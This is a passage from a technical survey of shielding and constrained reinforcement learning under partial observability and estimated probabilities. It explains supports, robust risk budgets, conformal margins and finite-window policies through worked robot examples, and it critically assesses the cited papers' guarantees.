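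An agent can know its support and still act unsafely. In the maze, a DQN agent without a shield received its support as an input. It estimated the value of going south at 784, and of the other directions at 733 or less, because south was a good move from most of the cells where it might be. It went south twice and hit a trap. Another unshielded agent also received the list of actions that a shield would allow, but still earned much less than a shielded agent that received only the raw observations.

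The shield often sped up learning too. In the maze, a random policy hit a trap after a dozen steps without a shield, but with one it reached the goal after about 47, so the shielded learner encountered the reward early. In the task that required slipping past patrols, the unshielded agent learned to hide in a corner for the whole episode and scored −100 out of a possible 991.

In other cases, the shield helped little. When the agent had to escape a faster robot, the shield raised a random policy's success rate only from about 1% to 8%. It seldom blocked anything, and the actions it blocked would rarely have led to a collision, so the learned policy improved only slightly. When the agent had to manage its fuel, a shield worsened results in very short episodes. An unshielded agent could gamble on reaching the goal within 13 steps and often succeeded, while the shielded one kept turning back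 to recharge. In the interception task, DQN and DDQN struggled to find the best policy even with a shield.

### Why the number of supports explodes

The number of supports depends mainly on how many states look alike, because all states in a support must fit the same observation. Nearly all cells in the maze look the same, so it has 1.1 billion supports (about 2³⁰) on a 6-by-6 grid with 37 states, and 2.9 × 10¹⁷ (about 2⁵⁸) on an 8-by-8 grid with 65 states. One patrol world with 13,021 states has no more supports than the 65-state maze.

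*Qualitative Analysis of POMDPs with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotics Applications* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues, 2014) uses this in a planner whose running time is exponential in the size of the largest support the agent can reach, not in the number of states. A better sensor therefore makes a shield faster to compute and less restrictive.

Every subset of a winning support is also winning, so Junges and colleagues store only the largest winning supports instead of listing supports one by one. They find these with a logic solver that searches for simple policies, which choose an action from the latest observation alone. The method then adds each policy it finds as a single new action and searches again.

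In one example, three cells look alike. The goal is south of the middle cell, and traps are south of the outer two. A robot that knows it is in one of the outer cells must go north, along the top row, and then south through the middle cell. No simple policy can do this, because the robot must go north in an outer cell and south in the middle one, and the two look the same. The solver first finds a policy that works from the top row, and the robot can then solve the problem by going north and following that policy.

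This method took 2 seconds on the 37-state maze and 30 on the 65-state one. A standard model checker applied to the supports took 6 seconds on the first and ran out of memory on the second. The solver may miss some winning supports, and the shield then blocks more actions than it needs to but remains safe.

### Splitting the model

*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the model into submodels, such as the four quarters of a grid, and computes a local shield for each. Each submodel also contains the states just across its border, where a run within that submodel stops. When the agent runs in the full model, each shield checks the part of the support that lies in its own submodel, and the agent may take only actions that all the shields allow.

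| World | Largest model solved whole | Largest listed model solved in parts | Size of submodel | Time in parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze of traps | 257 states | 401 states | 145 states | 1,605 s |
| Refuelling | 1,201 | 4,609 | 1,235 | 860 s |
| Escaping a robot | 10,368 | 16,391 | 7,121 | 1,609 s |
| Intercepting a robot | 9,690 | 49,235 | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

The whole-model method failed to solve any of the larger models within the limit of 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours). The paper claims an improvement of two orders of magnitude, but the state counts in the table grow by factors of only 1.6 to 5. The paper's method also solved an even larger escape world, though the paper doesn't give that world's total number of states.

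The local shields prevented all violations. With them, 75% of runs reached the goal during learning, compared with 90% with a whole-model shield and 25% without a shield. After learning, 95% of runs reached the goal with either kind of shield. The unshielded violation counts are identical to those in the earlier experiment, which averaged six worlds rather than four, so they may not come from new runs.

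Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu prove that the combined shield never lets the agent enter a bad state, but not that it always leaves the agent an action. In the earlier example, two corridors look alike, but one has the exit on the left and a shaft on the right, and the other has them reversed. If the corridors are in different submodels and the robot must turn, one local shield allows only left and the other only right, so the combined shield allows no action. A whole-model shield would have kept the robot out of this position. The paper also describes a procedure for reach-avoid rules, but gives no theorem for it.

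Robots that share a space can run into the same problem. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) tested several robots that each had their own shield and could not communicate. The robots chose at random among the actions their shields allowed, and they never collided. But with three robots on a crowded 4-by-4 grid, each seeing one cell in every direction, a shield ran out of safe actions in 41.4% of runs. When the robots could see two cells, this fell to 2.2%. With a more cautious shield, the robots never ran out of safe actions, but all three reached their targets in less than 1% of runs.

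Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, had already split models in a stricter way. Their method starts with the room containing the goal and works backwards. It accepts an exit from one room only if the exit leads into the next room's winning region. This can exclude places that a whole-model shield would allow, such as a cell from which the robot must first step back into the previous room. The method handled a model with 1.2 million states, and the robot entered no unsafe state in ten test runs.

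Those tests used a planner with a simulator, not a learner, and the planner represented the support with sampled states. Sheng and colleagues warn that a sample can miss an unsafe state. If a state has probability 1 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 states misses it 37% of the time. A strict guarantee needs the exact support, which the agent can compute from the graph.

### Adding a rule about time

Carr and colleagues tested only reach-avoid rules, but an automaton can extend their shields to rules about order. The 2017 shields already paired the states of a model with those of a safety automaton. When the state is hidden, the shield can track a support of such pairs. For the rule "never enter B before visiting A", the shield avoids the pairs that contain "broken". If the robot must also visit A eventually, the pairs that contain "met" become the goal.

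Suppose rooms A and C look alike and lie on opposite sides of a corridor, and the robot has lost track of which way it is facing. It goes through the door ahead. Its support is now {(A, met), (C, waiting)}, so the shield blocks any move into B because it might break the rule. The robot then crosses the corridor into the opposite room, and its support becomes {(C, met), (A, met)}. It still doesn't know which room it is in, but it has certainly visited A, so the shield no longer needs to block moves into B. Tracking the possible rooms and the possible automaton states separately would lose this information.

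How much the number of supports grows depends on whether the robot can tell which state the automaton is in. If the robot always recognises A and B, every support contains only one automaton state, and the number of supports grows at most in proportion to the size of the automaton. The same holds for a timetable because the robot can read a clock, so adding the minute of the day multiplies the number of supports by at most 1,440.

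If the automaton's state is hidden too, the number of possible supports grows exponentially with the number of automaton states. With 30 cells that look alike and two automaton states ("waiting" and "met"), there are 60 pairs and up to 2⁶⁰ supports, or about 10¹⁸, compared with about a billion for the cells alone. Many of these can't occur, but a larger automaton still makes the computation slower. On a 50-by-50 grid, Zhou and colleagues needed 1.8 seconds to build their reward from winning supports for a rule with a two-state automaton and 11 seconds for a rule with a three-state automaton, although the rules also differed in other ways.

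Some temporal rules require more than avoiding bad states. "Keep returning to the charger" reduces to reaching an exit, as in the algorithm by Baier and colleagues, so a shield can support it if the policy is fair. Asadi and colleagues note that it is undecidable whether any policy can almost surely satisfy "eventually stay in the dock for good". The designer can replace this rule with a stricter one, such as "be in the dock by step 100 and never leave it again". A shield can enforce the stricter rule by avoiding bad states, provided that some policy is certain to meet the deadline.

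## How can safety be guaranteed when the probabilities are estimated from data?

A shield built from a graph of possible transitions blocks every action that could lead to a violation. On an icy floor, where any move near a shaft might end in it, this can leave the robot with no allowed action. The designer then has to tolerate a small probability of violation, and the shield needs the probability of each slide. If these probabilities are unknown, they have to be estimated from data. Nearly all methods that do this assume that the robot can observe its state.

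### Why a single estimate misleads

Suppose the robot falls from a ledge on 10% of crossings, and the designer allows at most 5%. In a test of 20 crossings, the chance of no falls is 0.12 and the chance of exactly one is 0.27. In both cases the estimated risk is at most 5%. A shield that uses this estimate directly therefore allows the crossing after 39% of such tests, although the true risk is twice the limit.

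A confidence interval guards against this. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is computed from the count so that it contains the true probability for at least 95% of data sets. After 20 crossings without a fall, it runs from 0 to 0.168, so a shield that uses the upper end keeps the ledge closed. The upper end drops to 5% only after 72 crossings without a fall, so even a ledge with a true risk of 1% stays closed until then.

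The formula for the interval matters a lot when the event is rare. One estimator that Brorholt and colleagues test uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the same width however often the event occurs in a given number of trials. With that formula, the ledge needs 738 crossings without a fall.

Planning makes errors in point estimates worse, because a planner looks for the action that seems safest. If a robot tests ten ledges 20 times each, and every crossing has a 10% risk of a fall, there is a 73% chance that at least one ledge shows no falls. The planner will then send the robot there, although the true risk is still 10%. Errors also add up along a path, as the survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out. If the robot slips with probability 0.002 per step and the estimate is 0.001, the predicted risk of slipping within 100 steps is 9.5%, but the true risk is 18%.

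### Learning a model with error bars

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build their shield before training starts. They sample each action in each state many times and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of every transition. These intervals define a robust MDP, in which each transition probability is known only to lie in a set.

All the intervals have to be correct at once, so the allowed error is divided among them. With 1,000 transitions and an overall confidence of 95%, each interval needs a confidence of 99.995%. The ledge then needs 207 crossings without a fall instead of 72. This gives a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee that, with at least 95% confidence, the robust MDP contains the true one. If it doesn't, the error affects every run that uses the shield, not just one in twenty.

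Counts alone can't show that a transition is impossible. The designer must either supply the graph of possible transitions or assume a minimum probability for every possible transition. If that minimum is 1%, 368 identical outcomes rule out another outcome with 95% confidence.

The shield then pairs each state s with a state q of the automaton that detects bad prefixes of the safety rule, as in the product construction. For each pair it computes β(s, q), an upper bound on the probability of breaking the rule when the robot acts as safely as it can and the unknown probabilities are as bad as the data permit:

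β(s, q) = minₐ max over μ in P(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) β(s′, q′).

Here P(s, a) is the set of transition probabilities that fit the intervals, q′ is the automaton's next state, and β is 1 wherever the automaton has reached "broken". If β at the start is above the tolerated risk p, the designer can't build the shield and needs more data.

### A budget for risk

Checking each action separately is not enough. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with two decisions and a risk limit of 0.3. A robot can take the risky option at either decision alone and stay within the limit, but taking both leads to a violation with probability 0.36. Whether the robot may take the risky option at the second decision therefore depends on its choice at the first.

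Hamel-De le Court and colleagues handle this with a violation budget y, which starts at p and is the probability of violation that the robot may still incur. With each action, the robot also assigns a budget v(s′, q′) to every pair (s′, q′) that might come next. Each pair's budget must be at least its β, and the expected next budget, under the worst probabilities in the set, must not exceed y.

Suppose p is 0.10 and the route has two ledges, each with a risk-free staircase beside it. We estimate from the data that the risk of falling is between 0.02 and 0.06 on the first ledge and between 0.03 and 0.08 on the second.

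At the first ledge, the budget after a fall must be 1, because the rule is already broken. If v is the budget after a successful crossing, the condition is

0.06 × 1 + 0.94 × v ≤ 0.10,

so v can be at most 0.043. The robot crosses safely and reaches the second ledge with that budget. Crossing would need 0.08, so the shield doesn't allow it outright. It does allow a random choice that takes the ledge with probability 0.53 and the stairs otherwise, since 0.53 × 0.08 is just within 0.043. The total risk in the worst case is then 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.043, or 0.10. If the robot had taken the stairs first, it would still have its full budget of 0.10 and could cross the second ledge freely.

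The risk budget can also rise after a move. Suppose a move leads to a wet landing with probability at most 0.4 and otherwise to a dry one, from which the robot can continue without risk. The robot can then assign a budget of 0 to the dry landing and 0.25 to the wet one, because the total risk is at most 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, which is its current budget.

The shield of Brorholt and colleagues does not account for the risk already taken. It allows any action after which the robot can stay safe for a fixed number of steps with a probability of at least 1 − θ. With θ = 0.10, it would allow the robot onto both ledges, for a worst-case risk of 13.5%.

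### What "sound" and "optimal" mean

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield is sound, meaning that every policy it allows breaks the rule with probability at most p. This follows because the budget is always 1 once the rule is broken, and the expected budget never rises above its starting value p. If the robust MDP contains the true MDP, the bound also holds in the true MDP, from the first training episode.

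An optimal shield reduces reward only as much as the uncertainty requires. If β is exact, then for every policy that is safe under all the probabilities in the set, the shield allows one that earns at least as much. As the intervals shrink, the best reward the shield allows approaches the best that is safely achievable in the true environment. One version of the paper's error bound for this convergence has little practical use. It depends on the expected time until the robot's outcome is determined, and the paper's fallback formula for that time gives a number with more than 4,950 digits when there are 4,950 pairs and every possible transition has probability at least 0.1. The safety theorem doesn't depend on this bound.

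*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this result. It proves that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield can both make every policy safe and leave every safe policy unchanged. In its example, where the limit is 0.5, the agent moves at random to one of two places, and in each it can take an action that is certain to break the rule. A policy that takes this action in only one of the places is safe, but when the agent takes it in the first place, the shield can't determine what the agent would have done in the second.

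Both theorems hold because the budget shield gets more information. Before moving, the agent must declare how much risk to take in each place, for example 1 in the first and 0 in the second. In their experiments, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues don't let the learner choose this split. They add the same margin to β everywhere, so each place gets 0.5, and the agent can misbehave in either place with probability one half but never with certainty. The implementation is still safe, but it excludes some policies that the theorem permits.

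Heck and colleagues also compared shields with and without a memory of past risk, in a power-management task with a 1% risk limit. A reward-seeking agent on its own broke the rule in 47.9% of runs. Adding a common kind of shield, which only compares each action with the safest one available, didn't change this rate because the shield never intervened. A shield that took the history into account and extended its permissions between episodes reduced the rate to 1.0% while allowing 79% of the agent's choices. They prove that extending the permissions during an episode can let unsafe policies through, even if each version of the shield is safe by itself. These results assume that the transition probabilities are known exactly.

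### What the experiments found

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested six environments, with an overall confidence of 95% and between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action.

| Environment | Rule | Required probability | States or pairs in the shield's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | Use the fast mode at most 50 times in 100 steps | 0.5 | 1,040 |
| Media streaming, random danger level | Keep the danger level at 20 or below | 0.5 | 2,222 |
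| Grid with bombs | Never enter a bomb cell | 0.5 | 225 |
| Grid with bombs and medics | After any bomb, reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for the next step | 0.99 | 4,950 |
| Pacman | Never meet the ghost | 0.95 | 4,624 |
| Pacman on a slippery floor | Never meet the ghost | 0.5 | 4,624 |

The fourth rule is time-dependent, and its automaton has 22 states.

Experiments compared the robust shield with one from *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which needs exact probabilities. The older shield was given either the true probabilities or point estimates. With point estimates, it frequently earned high rewards but often missed the required probability at small and moderate sample sizes. The robust shield met the requirement whenever it could be built, whether or not the graph was known. Its rewards were lower at first but came close to those of the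 shield with true probabilities as the number of samples grew. On the slippery Pacman floor, the smallest samples left too much uncertainty for any shield to meet the requirement.

The paper plots violation rates without listing the numbers, and each evaluation consists of 15 episodes in each of three training runs. Even 45 episodes without a violation would be consistent with a true violation rate of up to 7.9%. That would be enough to check a required safety probability of 0.5, but not one of 0.99, for which the case for safety depends on the theorem.

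The method also needs a lot of data. On the 225-cell grid with five actions, 20,000 samples per state-action pair is 22.5 million transitions. Two related approaches try to reduce this number. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) uses sets that link the probabilities of different transitions, and finds them substantially tighter than separate intervals. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) splits the state into parts and learns how each part changes from only the parts that influence it. For example, if the ice is equally slippery everywhere, a slide in one cell is evidence about all the others.

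### Falling back on a safe controller

Other methods let the learner act only while a backup policy could still keep it safe. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) train such a policy to minimise the probability of breaking an automaton rule. The learner may take an action at step t if taking it and then switching to the backup carries a risk below εₜ. The designer fixes these limits in advance so that they add up to at most ε. Fixed limits are simpler than a budget but leave more of the allowed risk unused. With ε = 0.10 spread evenly over 100 steps, each step's limit is 0.001, and the first ledge stays closed even if the robot takes no other risk all day.

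*RECREG* guarantees safety from the start only if the transition probabilities are known. If the agent estimates them, the guarantee becomes statistical, and if it learns the risk directly without a model, the theory guarantees only convergence. *ProSh* (2025) also works without a model and attaches a budget to each state, but the budget limits expected discounted cost, and the method's guarantees are only approximate.

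For machines with continuous motion, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) replaces counts with Gaussian processes, statistical models that attach an error bar to each prediction. The designer must supply a simple backup controller and a region that this controller never leaves. Before each action, the shield predicts the next N steps as a series of ellipsoids that should contain the true state. It allows the action if every ellipsoid lies in the safe region and the last one lies in the backup controller's region.

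After training, this method had no violations in any of ten simulated tasks, while a standard method that limits only expected cost had violations in every run on four of them. Violations occurred early in training, when the Gaussian process models were not yet accurate. On a hopping robot, the backup controller took over at every step, so the robot stayed upright and the learned policy never acted.

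The ellipsoids are also too small for the stated confidence, because their radius comes from the one-dimensional normal distribution. For εₜ = 0.0001 the radius is 3.72 standard deviations, but in two dimensions a normally distributed state falls outside such an ellipse with a probability of about 0.001, ten times the limit. A larger radius would fix this but cause more interventions.

### Conformal prediction

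Conformal prediction uses past prediction errors to set a margin for the next one, without assuming any particular distribution. Suppose a model has made 99 predictions, and the designer wants the next error to stay within the margin with a probability of at least 98%. The margin is the 98th smallest of the 99 errors. The new error can exceed it only by being one of the two largest of all 100 errors, which has a probability of 2% if all orderings of the errors are equally likely (a condition called exchangeability). In general, with t past errors and a failure probability δ, the margin is the ⌈(t + 1)(1 − δ)⌉th smallest error.

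*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to robots whose mass or friction changes between episodes and is not measured. A neural network infers from recent movements how the robot currently responds. The shield samples several candidate actions, predicts where each would lead, and subtracts a conformal margin from the predicted distance to danger. It then chooses among the best actions whose distance is still positive. If there are none, it takes the least unsafe action.

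Exchangeability is doubtful here because both the friction and the policy change. The shield also picks the actions with the most favourable predictions, and those predictions are more likely than average to be too favourable, as with the ten ledges. Kwon and colleagues therefore use an adaptive version that adjusts the margin as new errors come in. Their theorem assumes that the margin holds with probability 1 − δ at each step. It then bounds the long-run share of unsafe steps by δ + ε̄(1 − δ), where ε̄ is between 0 and 1 and depends on how often the shield finds a safe action. With their setting of δ = 0.02, the bound permits 20 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000 even in the ideal case of ε̄ = 0, and it permits a violation at every step if ε̄ is 1.

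In simulated driving and pushing tasks, the shield, combined with a training penalty for risky actions, balanced reward and safety better than six other methods, even though those methods were given the true friction and mass. The advantage held for friction and mass values outside the training range. Episodes took 5% to 45% longer to run.

### Who takes the risk of collecting the data

Every statistical guarantee applies only after someone has gathered the data. For the ledge, if the true risk of a fall is 1% per crossing, 72 real crossings have a 52% chance of including at least one fall. The robot that later relies on the shield is safe partly because another robot, or a simulated one, has already taken that risk.

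| Method | What the designer supplies | Where the data come from | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Graph or smallest probability | Simulator or earlier runs, before training | Nobody in a simulator; otherwise the earlier robots |
| Brorholt and colleagues | Graph | The agent's own training | The agent, mostly in early episodes |
| Goodall | Backup controller and its region | The agent's own training | The agent, until the model is accurate |
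| Kwon and colleagues | Measure of distance to danger | A million steps by a previously trained policy, then the agent's own | That policy, then the agent |

A safety guarantee based on simulated data depends on how closely the simulator matches the real environment. If the simulated floor is less icy than the real one, 20,000 samples per action will produce a precise guarantee for the simulated floor, but it may not hold on the real one.

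Brorholt and colleagues collect the data while the shield is running, so they must choose whether it allows actions whose risk is uncertain. Suppose the limit is 20% and the data put an action's risk between 10% and 30%. A robust shield uses the upper bound and blocks the action, so the agent may never learn more about it. An optimistic shield uses the lower bound and allows the action, so the interval shrinks as data come in, but the agent may be taking a 30% risk in the meantime.

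### Why hidden states block the extension

No published method appears to extend the PAC guarantee with a violation budget to environments with hidden states. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues list stochastic games and better learning techniques as future work, but not partial observability. For partially observable settings, Goodall and Belardinelli (October 2026) mention only guarantees that require a known transition structure, like those of graph-based shields.

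Some methods come close to handling partial observability. The Pacman shield doesn't need the coins' positions, because coins don't affect the ghost, but it does need all the information that matters for safety. Kwon and colleagues hide the friction from the robot but let it observe its position. Goodall allows noisy measurements, provided the noise is normally distributed with a known size, so each reading gives the state approximately.

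The first obstacle is that a robot that can't see its state can't count how often an action leads to each state. Suppose two halves of a corridor look alike, and the robot slips on 10% of moves in one half and never in the other. If it spends equal time in both and slips 10 times in 200 moves, the 95% confidence interval for the slip probability is 2.4% to 9.0%. This interval contains the average risk of 5%, but not the actual risk in either half. A policy that later stays in the slippery half will slip more often than the interval's upper end, and more data of the same kind would only narrow the interval around 5%.

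The second obstacle is the budget, which the shield assigns to the next state and must look up when the robot gets there. If states are hidden, the shield would have to attach the budget to a belief instead, and the belief depends on the very probabilities that are uncertain. Suppose the data show only that the earlier hazard sensor misses between 30% and 60% of hazards. After one "clear" reading, the probability of a hazard lies between 0.077 and 0.143. After three, it lies between 0.009 and 0.069, so the ratio of the upper value to the lower has grown from about two to more than seven. A robust shield would have to carry this whole range forward and guard against the worst value in it.

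The undecidability results for POMDPs rule out an algorithm that always finds the exact lowest risk, and therefore an optimal shield in general. A sound shield is still possible because it needs only an upper bound on the risk, as long as that bound holds for every belief and every model that the data permit.

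## What can be guaranteed when both the state and the probabilities are unknown?

An agent that knows neither the state nor the probabilities can still have a guarantee if the designer limits the average cost instead of the probability of a violation. In October 2026, Zaccaria and colleagues published the first result of this kind that holds after a finite amount of learning and bounds both how much reward the agent loses and how far it exceeds the cost limit.

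The agent acts on a short record of recent events as if it were the state. How well this works depends on how quickly old observations stop mattering.

### A window of recent events

A window of length l contains the last l + 1 observations and the l actions between them. Designers used such windows long before a theory existed for them. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Dynamical Systems* (Uehara, Sekhari and colleagues, 2022) mentions DQN, which played video games from its last four observations. There are finitely many windows, so they can serve as the states of an ordinary constrained MDP.

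Zaccaria and colleagues compute a belief for each window by applying Bayes' rule as if the run had started at the beginning of the window. This can leave out relevant evidence. Suppose the earlier robot's hazard sensor raises an alarm and then reads "clear" twice. Given the full history, the probability of a hazard is 0.163. A window of only the last two observations excludes the alarm and gives 0.027. Under the rule "enter only if the probability is below 0.1", the robot would enter if it used the window but not if it used the full history.

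### When old observations stop mattering

The theory therefore assumes filter stability, which means that old observations matter less and less for the present belief. Let b and b′ be the beliefs after two different histories, and let b₊ and b′₊ be the beliefs after the same further action and observation. The assumption is that for some κ between 0 and 1, and for all histories, actions and observations,

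‖b₊ − b′₊‖ ≤ (1 − κ) · ‖b − b′‖.

The distance ‖b − b′‖ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two beliefs. For a cell that is either clear or hazardous, this is the absolute difference in hazard probability.

κ is the rate of forgetting. Suppose the robot has no sensor, and a cleaning crew and new spills together have a 50% chance of randomly resetting the cell's condition at each step. Any difference between two beliefs then halves at each step, so κ is 0.5.

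The assumption fails if the cell never changes. The hazard probability is 0.077 after one "clear" reading and 0.009 after three. If an alarm follows, the probabilities rise to 0.37 and 0.06, so the gap between them grows from 0.07 to 0.31 when it should have shrunk. This kind of filter stability comes from random changes in the state that are fast enough relative to how informative the observations are.

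*Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) uses conditions that are easier to check. Every state must be reachable from every other in one step with probability at least α, and every observation must have probability at least β in every state. With S states, the rate of forgetting in the paper's bound is Sαβ, which can't exceed one divided by the number of possible observations. With four observations it is at most 0.25, and it reaches that value only if the next state is completely random and the observations reveal nothing about it, in which case memory is useless.

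Another approach relies on informative sensors. Uehara and colleagues use a result in which the necessary window grows in proportion to 1/σ⁴, apart from logarithmic factors, where σ is the smallest value of ‖Ox‖₁/‖x‖₁ over all nonzero vectors x. Here O is the matrix of observation probabilities and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The robot's sensor, which misses 30% of hazards, has a σ of 0.5. The faulty one, which misses 60%, has a σ of 0.2, so it needs a window about 39 times as long. Their analysis covers reward but not safety constraints.

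### The price of a longer window

Under filter stability, the belief from a window of length l differs from the belief from the full history by at most (1 − κ)ˡ. This error affects the expected cost of the current step and also the prediction of the next observation, which shifts all later costs. Adding up both effects over a discounted run, Zaccaria and colleagues find that the value of any window policy, in reward or in cost, differs between the window model and the real environment by at most

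δ(l) = 2(1 − κ)ˡ / (1 − γ)².

Rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 at each step, so with γ = 0.9 no value can exceed 10. The table gives δ(l) for this γ and the number of full windows with four observations and four actions.

| Window length l | Error if κ = 0.5 | Error if κ = 0.1 | Number of full windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.5 | 131 | 262,144 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 70 | 4 × 10¹² |
| 20 | 0.0002 | 24 | 5 × 10²⁴ |
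| 66 | Practically 0 | 0.2 | 10⁸⁰ |

With κ = 0.5, a ten-step window gives a useful error bound, but the learner then needs a table with over four trillion rows. With κ = 0.1, the same window gives an error bound of 70 on a quantity that can't exceed 10, so the bound is uninformative. Reducing it to 0.2 takes a 66-step window, which requires a table too large for any computer to store.

The number of samples needed grows even faster than the table. In Jordan and Kamgarpour's bound, each extra step in the window multiplies this number by at least 256 when there are four actions and four observations.

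### A tighter limit and a moving penalty

A policy that meets the cost limit d in the window model may exceed it in the real environment by up to δ(l). Training with the stricter limit d′ = d − δ(l) corrects for this, because any policy that meets d′ in the window model also meets d in the real environment.

This works only if some policy has a cost at least ξ below the limit d, with ξ greater than 2δ(l). If d = 0.7, ξ can be at most 0.7, so δ(l) must be below 0.35. With γ = 0.9 and κ = 0.5, the window then needs at least ten steps, and the stricter limit is about 0.5.

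To find a policy, Zaccaria and colleagues use a primal-dual algorithm, which alternates between improving the policy and adjusting a penalty λ on cost. In round k, each action a in each window g has a score Qₖ(g, a), which is its expected long-run reward minus λₖ times its expected long-run cost. The updates are

πₖ₊₁(a | g) ∝ πₖ(a | g) · exp(η₁ Qₖ(g, a)),

λₖ₊₁ = λₖ + η₂ (cost of πₖ − d′),

where η₁ and η₂ are step sizes, and the algorithm keeps λ between zero and a fixed maximum. Actions with high scores become more likely. The penalty rises while the policy costs too much and falls when it has room to spare.

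Suppose that in some window, crossing a wet floor has a long-run reward of 5 and a cost of 2, while a detour has a reward of 4 and no cost. At λ = 0, crossing scores higher, and one update with η₁ = 0.5 raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.62. If the policy then exceeds the cost limit, λ grows. Once λ passes 0.5, the detour scores higher and the probability of crossing falls.

A moving penalty also works for the earlier patrol robot, which no fixed penalty could help. It works because the robot favours one room in some rounds and the other room in others. However, the policies then meet the requirement only as a collection, and any single policy may fail it.

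### What the theorem covers

The main theorem bounds the average cost and lost reward over all K policies that the algorithm produces. With the stricter limit, the average cost exceeds d by at most the sum of two terms, one for errors in estimating the scores and one that shrinks like 1/√K. The bound on lost reward has the same two terms with larger constants, plus a third for the window error δ(l).

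The constants are large. With γ = 0.9, four actions and the limit of 0.7 from above, the second term is about 360/√K. After 10,000 rounds, it allows an excess of 3.6, about five times the limit. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 13 million rounds, even if the scores are exact.

Estimating the scores from experience adds the condition that the agent must keep visiting every relevant window often enough. Nobody has shown that the algorithm meets this condition, and its policy update can make some actions so rare that the agent stops visiting some windows often enough. If the condition holds, the number of samples needed grows roughly with the inverse fourth power of the error that data can remove, so halving that error takes about 16 times as much data. The window itself also causes some error, which more data cannot remove.

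The theorem compares the policies' average cost with the limit, so a policy with zero cost can offset one with twice the permitted cost. It does not bound the last policy's cost, although that is the policy most designers would want to deploy. Single episodes can also exceed the limit, as with any bound on expected cost. The theorem also assumes a fixed limit, and limits that change between episodes need a separate analysis.

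The agent is also not safe while it learns. The algorithm starts with random actions and no penalty on cost. It can estimate the scores either by running each new policy in the real environment or by using the method of Jordan and Kamgarpour, which collects all its data by acting at random. Zaccaria and colleagues leave safe exploration and a guarantee for the final policy to future work.

### The gridworld experiments

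Zaccaria and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 7-by-7 grid. The agent has to reach a goal on the far side while keeping its discounted number of visits to unsafe cells at or below 0.692. It observes only one of five labels, such as "edge" or "near-hazard". The label is random 10% of the time, and the direction of movement is random 30% of the time. The table shows the averages over all policies after 10,000 rounds.

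| Window length l | Reward | Cost above the limit | Cost above the limit without the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.599 | 0.682 | 1.158 |
| 1 | 1.885 | 0.541 | 0.695 |
| 2 | 2.750 | 0.331 | 0.840 |
| 3 | 3.175 | 0.299 | 1.504 |
| 4 | 3.329 | 0.237 | 0.922 |

Memory clearly helps. With four steps of memory, the agent earns 97% of the reward of a reference policy that stays within the limit and was computed with full knowledge of the probabilities. But the agent's cost is still 34% over the limit. This excess falls by about 23% on average with each extra step of memory. If that continued, a ten-step window would bring the excess below 0.05, but a grid with 49 cells has 5 × 10¹³ such windows.

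These runs don't test learning with unknown probabilities, because the algorithm computed its scores exactly from the known model. In a separate test, the agent estimated the scores from 64 runs of 100 steps in each round, or 64 million steps over 10,000 rounds. Using estimates generally made both reward and cost worse.

The main runs also used the original limit instead of a stricter one, because κ was unknown. In tests with l = 3, stricter limits reduced both the cost and the reward. The step sizes from the theorem reduced violations further, but the reward then improved much more slowly.

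The experiments support the idea of using windows more than they support the theorem, because the gridworld does not satisfy filter stability. The agent can never leave the goal. An agent at the start knows it isn't at the goal, while one that has read "goal" often enough is almost certain it is there. If both take the same action and get the same observation, their beliefs remain almost completely different, so no κ above zero satisfies the condition. The definition of a window's belief is also a problem, because every run starts in the same cell, at least six moves from the goal, and a four-step window that begins there could never include the goal. The experiments presumably started the windows from a broader distribution, which Jordan and Kamgarpour explicitly allow.

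### Adding a rule about time

The theorem is about costs, but an automaton could turn a temporal rule into a cost. For "never enter B before visiting A", the cost would be 1 when the automaton enters its "broken" state and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, any violation in the first 20 steps has a discounted cost of at least 0.12, so a limit of 0.012 keeps the probability of such a violation below 10%. But a robot that always breaks the rule at step 50 has a discounted cost of only 0.005 and meets the limit.

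A window can't replace the automaton, because a ten-step window doesn't show that the robot visited A eleven steps ago. If the robot always recognises A and B, it can act on the pair (window, automaton state), which multiplies the size of the table only by the number of automaton states. The proof by Zaccaria and colleagues should still apply, since the automaton state is always known and filter stability has to hold only for the environment's state. The conditions of Jordan and Kamgarpour would not be met, because they require a possible transition between any two states, and the automaton never goes from "met" back to "waiting".

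If A looks like another room, the automaton's state is hidden too, and filter stability has to hold for pairs of environment state and automaton state, which it generally doesn't. Suppose one robot assigns probability 1 to having visited A and another assigns probability 0. After both have spent 100 steps in the same featureless corridor, their beliefs are as far apart as before. A designer would have to check the assumption of filter stability first, and it is likely to fail for any rule that depends on a single event in the distant past.

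Windows work better for rules with short deadlines. To check "after any bomb, reach a medic within ten steps", the robot needs to remember only slightly more than ten steps.

### Memories learned from camera images

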